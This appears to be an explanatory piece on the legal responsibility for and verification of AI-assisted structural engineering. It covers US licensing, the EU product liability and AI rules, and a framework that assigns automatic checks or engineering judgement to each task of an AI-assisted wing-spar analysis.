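In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing takes professional responsibility for it. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which broadly means directing the work and making its engineering decisions. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents that others prepared outside their direction and control. An engineer who only reads the agent's finished report may not meet this standard, while one who sets the loads, approves the supports and checks the result is much more likely to meet it.

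ASCE stated in a policy adopted in 2024 that AI cannot be accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers to tell a language model which responsibilities remain with humans, and warns that these models cannot reliably perform calculations. The warning applies less to an agent that passes its calculations to a solver, but the agent still chooses what the solver calculates.

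These duties do not cover every design. In many US states, engineers who design products for a manufacturer do not need a licence, so the pump bracket may not need a seal. The manufacturer itself then has to name the responsible engineer and give that person the time and authority the role requires.

Legal responsibility can also fall on one company even when several contributed to a failure. After the Sleipner accident, lawyers exempted the subcontractors and concentrated the claim on Norwegian Contractors, whose owner was the only company large enough to pay. The parties settled out of court in 1997. SINTEF's technical reports remained confidential until then, so other engineers waited six years for the full details.

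The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the pump falls on someone, the bracket manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that an engineer reviewed the agent's report. It may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but engineers have understood resonance for more than a century.

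The directive also counts software as a product, along with digital files that directly control manufacturing machines, so the agent's supplier could face a claim too. The injured person would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the fall, which is much harder than showing that the bracket broke. The manufacturer should settle in its contract with the supplier who would pay. The directive does not cover property used only for work, so the owner of the damaged machine would probably also have to rely on a contract.

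Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they may presume that the product was defective. Review records could count against a company if, for example, they showed that its reviewers missed half of the planted errors and the company changed nothing. That is a reason to act on the records rather than stop keeping them, because without them a company would find it hard to show how it had checked the design.

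The EU AI Act probably places few duties on the bracket manufacturer. Its strictest rules for products apply to AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, or are such products themselves. The bracket agent has no function in the finished machine, so on a plain reading it is not a safety component. An agent built into the machine to stop the pump when it vibrates could be one. The Act places separate duties, including technical documentation, on companies that supply general-purpose models.

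The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees. A design agent could fall into that category if the manufacturer let it score reviewers' seeded-error tests and used the scores to judge their performance. A person or a simple script should score the tests instead.

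## Choosing a check for each task: a wing-spar analysis

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Puxue Tan (2026) proposes choosing a check for each task instead of applying the same review to everything an agent produces. A script measures bolt holes more reliably than a tired reviewer, but no script can determine whether a specification has left out a load. Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing.

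A task here is a piece of work small enough that one kind of check suits all of it. For example, writing a stress report is two tasks, because software can compare the numbers with the solver's output, but an engineer has to judge whether the text is clear and complete.

### Five arrangements with different guarantees

| Arrangement | How the company accepts a result | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
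| Exact automatic check | A fixed program tests the AI's output and rejects it if any condition fails | Every accepted result meets the written conditions, provided the program tests them correctly |
| Calibrated acceptance | Software scores the AI's output and accepts scores above a threshold, which the company sets using a sample with known answers | The error rate among accepted results stays below a stated limit, with a stated confidence |
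| Human judgement | An authorised engineer accepts or rejects an AI draft, or does the task with AI advice | A named person made the decision, and the record shows what the AI contributed |
| Retained conventional tool | An established program does the task within the range for which it has evidence | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
| No AI | People do the task themselves | No AI output went into the result |

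Calibrated acceptance suits work that recurs in large numbers. Tan's example is an agent that summarises inspection records for many similar parts. Engineers check a sample of the summaries, and the company sets the threshold so that

P(error rate ≤ α and share accepted ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α is the highest tolerable error rate among accepted summaries, c is the smallest useful share of summaries accepted, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Without the condition on c, software that rejected every summary would qualify. If the company fixes the threshold in advance, then by the 3/n rule it needs about 300 accepted summaries without an error for α = 1%. If the software accepts 60% of summaries, the engineers would have to check about 500 in all.

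This guarantee no longer holds when the supplier changes the model or the company starts making different parts. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, adds that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

Tan does not rank the arrangements, because they guarantee different things. An exact check of four hole diameters lets no wrong diameter through but covers very little of the bracket. A calibrated check of whole stress reports covers more but tolerates some errors. An engineer's signature gives no error rate, and automation bias may have influenced it. The FZI framework, by contrast, puts every use of AI into one of four ordered risk classes.

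To assign an arrangement, a company first asks whether a conventional tool already does the task. If one does and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the company keeps it. If AI cannot contribute or the rules forbid its use, people do the task without it. If AI may advise but not produce the result, an engineer does the task with its advice. For the remaining tasks, the company uses an exact automatic check if it has one, a calibrated check if it doesn't, and an engineer's ruling if it has neither.

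The company may count only checks that already exist. Tan applied this rule to the records of an April 2026 spar analysis and divided them into 22 items. None had a working exact or calibrated check. The original record described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only human decisions that nobody had properly recorded. Tan wrote several of the missing checks before running the analysis again.

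Each task also needs complete evidence before AI may take part, such as test results for the checking program or the name of the authorised engineer. None of the 22 items met this requirement. Even a solver run whose forces balanced almost perfectly failed, because the record cited no validation evidence for the solver. The old analysis may have been correct, but nobody could have confirmed that from the record.

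### A part that passes every check

Before software can test a requirement such as "the bracket must carry the pump safely", someone has to translate it into conditions with numbers. Tan treats this translation as a task with its own check. For this bracket, the conditions might be four holes in the right places, a plate 10 mm thick and a peak stress of at most 120 MPa under a load of 980 newtons.

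The agent's bracket meets all the written conditions, yet the running pump can crack it through resonance. The checking program has made no mistake, and a program mathematically proven correct would have accepted the same bracket. Such a proof shows only that the program tests the written conditions. Neither the proof nor an engineer's approval of the conditions proves that they capture an informal requirement.

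If the manufacturer adds a condition on natural frequency, it creates a new version of the checkable requirement. Under Tan's rules, it must then re-examine every check that depends on the old version. It should also look again at the brackets already in service.

Dividing checks between software and people can also leave some hazards unchecked. Suppose the script checks dimensions and stress, and the manufacturer tells its engineer to review only the choice of material and the clarity of the drawing. Both complete their assigned checks, but neither covers vibration. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires evidence that a list of parts or hazards is complete before anyone draws a conclusion from checking each item.

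Experience in aviation suggests that this gap deserves more attention than the checking programs do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover all the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not address a fault in a single sensor. They give only this example and no count of accidents, and aircraft makers verify their software far more thoroughly than a bracket workshop would.

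The same gap affects whether an agent with an automatic check does better than the engineers it replaces. Tan shows that the share of results meeting the real requirement changes by at least

a (q − η − γ).

Here a is the share of AI results that the check accepts, and q is the engineers' error rate on those jobs. Among the accepted results, η is the share that breaks the written conditions, and γ is the share that meets them but fails the real requirement. With a correct exact check, η is zero and the change equals a(q − γ).

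Suppose the check accepts 80% of the agent's brackets, and 2% of these would fail through vibration. If engineers would have got 4% of the same brackets wrong, using the agent lowers the overall error rate by 0.8 × (0.04 − 0.02), or 1.6 percentage points. But the accepted brackets may be the easy jobs, which engineers get wrong only 1% of the time. Using the agent would then raise the error rate by 0.8 points. The calculation assumes a steady stream of similar jobs and a fallback for rejected designs that works as well as the old process. In practice, γ is very hard to estimate, because the company would have to know which failures its conditions miss.

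### Seventeen tasks and one AI-written model

Tan's aluminium spar segment is 2.4 metres long. It has flanges along the top and bottom, a vertical web between them with four round holes, and three stiffeners that support the web. The simulation fixes one end and loads the other, first in one direction and then in the opposite one.

| Arrangement | Tasks in the spar analysis |
|---|---|
| Exact automatic check (1) | Writing the CAD program |
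| Retained conventional tools (6) | Meshing; preparing the solver's input files; running the solver; extracting the results; comparing them with the criteria; assembling the report's numbers |
| Engineer rules on an AI draft (4) | Geometry specification; suitability of the CAD model for the analysis; acceptance criteria; text of the report |
| Engineer decides with AI advice (6) | Load cases and simplifications; adequacy of the mesh; adequacy of the analysis; interpretation of the results; response to unresolved criteria; review of the whole study |

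The six tasks done with conventional tools used no AI. For example, comparing a stress with its limit takes one short calculation, and checking an AI's answer would mean doing that calculation anyway. Calibrated acceptance was impossible because a single spar provides no recurring jobs to sample. Before the run, Tan completed the evidence for all 17 tasks and recorded digital fingerprints of 61 files so that any later change to the criteria or tools could be detected.

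Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to Tan's reference program, the checking software or any later result. The checking software ran the program, which had to finish within 120 seconds and produce exactly one CAD file in metres. The software then reopened the file and made 23 checks, which covered the number and type of faces, the positions of the flanges, web and stiffeners, the centres and radii of the holes, the areas and the overall size. Lengths had to match the specification to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

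The program passed all 23 checks on its first attempt. If it had failed, the model would have received a list of the failed conditions and up to two more attempts. After three failures, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same checks. If the engineer's program had failed too, the work would have stopped.

One success is almost no evidence that the model is reliable, because the bound that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used only gives a success rate of at least 5%. Confidence in the geometry comes from the checking software, which Tan had tested on 32 cases. Fifteen contained a deliberate error in the geometry, such as a hole 1 mm out of place or a file in millimetres, and the software rejected them all. It also rejected three programs that tried to reach the network, write outside their folder or start another program. Because Tan chose the errors, the tests may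 omit kinds of mistake that a language model would make. Rodrigues and colleagues found such an omission in their own CAD checks only after an engineering review.

The later programs enforced the decision. The meshing program accepted only geometry that had passed, and the solver started only after another program had checked all 21 input files. An agent could not have replaced the approved model with a different one halfway through.

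### Low stresses that did not pass

A finite-element result depends partly on the size of the elements. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis with a finer mesh, and if the result hardly changes, it has converged. Tan used three meshes, the finest with 47,046 elements, and measured the change from the medium mesh to the fine one:

c = |q_fine − q_medium| / |q_fine|,

where q is the result in question. Before the run, Tan had set a limit of 1% for displacement and buckling and 5% for stress. The following results are for the first load direction, with the displacement and stresses at the highest load.

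| Result | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of the tip | 31.351 mm | 31.354 mm | 0.01% | Yes |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Stress in the web | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | Yes |
| Stress in the flange | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | No |
| Stress in the stiffeners | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | No |

The fine mesh gave a stress of 246.5 MPa, well below the flange's yield strength of 469 MPa but 35% higher than the medium mesh gave. Nobody knew what value the stress would converge to. If each further refinement added another 35%, the third would take the stress past the yield strength.

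The stress might also never settle, because the calculated stress at a perfectly sharp corner or rigid connection in a model can grow without end as the elements shrink, although no real part behaves this way. Tan did not establish whether this had happened or whether the mesh was still too coarse to capture a real peak. An engineer has to decide, because unlimited growth calls for a better model of the connection, while a coarse mesh needs refining. The software therefore passed none of the four stress criteria, which covered two load levels in each direction, and referred them to engineering judgement under Tan's rules.

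Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak at the fixed end, so the criteria excluded the first 200 mm of the flange. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where a rigid connection introduces the load and the approved rule excluded nothing. Tan's own criteria therefore didn't fully match the requirement they were meant to check.

Tan did not exclude the second end as well, because an engineer who may choose exclusions after seeing the results can remove any inconvenient peak. After recording the verdicts, Tan calculated that the flange stress away from both ends changed by only 0.2%, to 179.7 MPa. Excluding the second end would still have left the criteria unresolved, because the stiffener stress changed by 13% even when Tan left out the areas next to the flanges.

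Tan's judgement did not establish whether the stresses were correct either. Tan recorded them as a limitation and left a better model for a later version. In a commercial project, someone would have to do that work before release.

A similar rule might have helped the designers of Sleipner A, whose mesh was too coarse in the tricell walls.

The spar did pass the check for buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of a slender part. The calculated buckling load was 4.8 times the applied load in one direction and 12.1 times in the other, while Tan required 1.5. These figures assume a perfectly shaped spar and depend on how the model supports it sideways.

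Tan also did not mark the comparison with a more detailed, nonlinear analysis as a pass, although the two analyses agreed within the 5% limit. The model of the connection at the loaded end is accurate only for small rotations, so Tan had decided in advance to leave this result to judgement. The caution was justified, because the moments in the nonlinear run were out of balance by about 0.02%. That is close to θ²/2, the error expected from such a connection at the calculated rotation of θ = 0.0202 radians.

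Of the 17 tasks, 12 passed, three needed further judgement, and two were decisions made before the run, with no result to assess. The comparison with the criteria passed because the software applied them correctly. A manager who saw only "12 passed, none failed" could miss that the spar met none of the stress criteria.

### From task records to a safety case

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, applies to a particular use and setting. The British Ministry of Defence lists the minimum evidence one needs in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024). Records like Tan's would supply part of that evidence.

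| Evidence needed | What the task records supply | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| The product meets its safety requirements | The result of every check, including unresolved ones | A decision on each unresolved result |
| The requirements are valid | The scope of the checkable version and the name of the person who approved it | A hazard analysis that looks for missing conditions, such as vibration |
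| The assessment suits the level of risk | The reason for each arrangement | A severity rating, since Tan's questions do not ask how bad an error would be |
| Key staff are competent | The name and authority of each decision-maker | Evidence of their training and experience |

For the bracket, the main claim might be that it can safely carry its running pump above a walkway. Three claims would support it: the part has the approved shape, that shape withstands the specified loads, and the specification includes every important load. The log of an exact check supports the claim about shape, and converged stress results support the claim about strength. The claim about the specification needs a hazard study, a shake test or both.

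ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows engineers to build such an argument down from the main claim or up from existing evidence. Starting with the task records would be quicker, but they cover only what someone decided to check. A team that starts with the main claim is more likely to notice that nothing supports the claim about loads.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who write and review safety cases tend to look for confirmation. They recommend writing doubts into the argument and either refuting each one or accepting it as a remaining risk. Such doubts could include that the pump may shake the bracket at its natural frequency, or that the spar's stresses have not converged.

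Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that unannounced model updates can undermine a safety case. An exact check reduces this problem because the claim about the bracket's shape depends on the checking program and stays valid when the model changes. A claim that rests on calibrated acceptance needs a new sample after the model changes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, likewise argue for focusing on the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

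The checking program then has to be more trustworthy than the agent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises keeping machine learning out of such safeguards and analysing whether the safeguard and the component it guards could fail for the same reason. Tan's CAD check is a conventional program, but it enforced dimensions that an AI suggested and Tan adopted. A wrong dimension among them could have passed all 23 checks, so Tan's own review was the main protection.

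### The limits of a single run

Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the checking software and made every engineering judgement, so anything Tan overlooked in one role could easily have gone unnoticed in the others. Another engineer might also divide the analysis into different tasks and choose different arrangements. Nobody has yet repeated the solver runs independently, tried the framework on a second engineering workflow or tested the calibrated arrangement.

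Even together, the 17 records do not guarantee that the whole analysis is correct. If each task had a 99% chance of being correct and errors were independent, the chance that all 17 were correct would be only 84% (0.99¹⁷). In practice, the errors would not be independent, because a wrong dimension in the specification affects every later task. Tan does not settle how to combine the records.

Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or would meet certification rules. The criteria were the project's own, and the material strengths came from a 2003 US military handbook that the Department of Defense cancelled in 2006. The old source did not affect the verdicts, because the stress criteria had already failed on convergence, but a real project would have to use current values.

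Tan also makes no claim about productivity, because the study did not compare the agent with an engineer working in the usual way. For one spar, Tan prepared 17 records, a checking program and 32 tests of that program, which may well have taken longer than modelling the spar by hand. A manufacturer of 2,000 similar brackets a year could reuse most of this work, but it would have to time both methods to find out whether the agent saves time.
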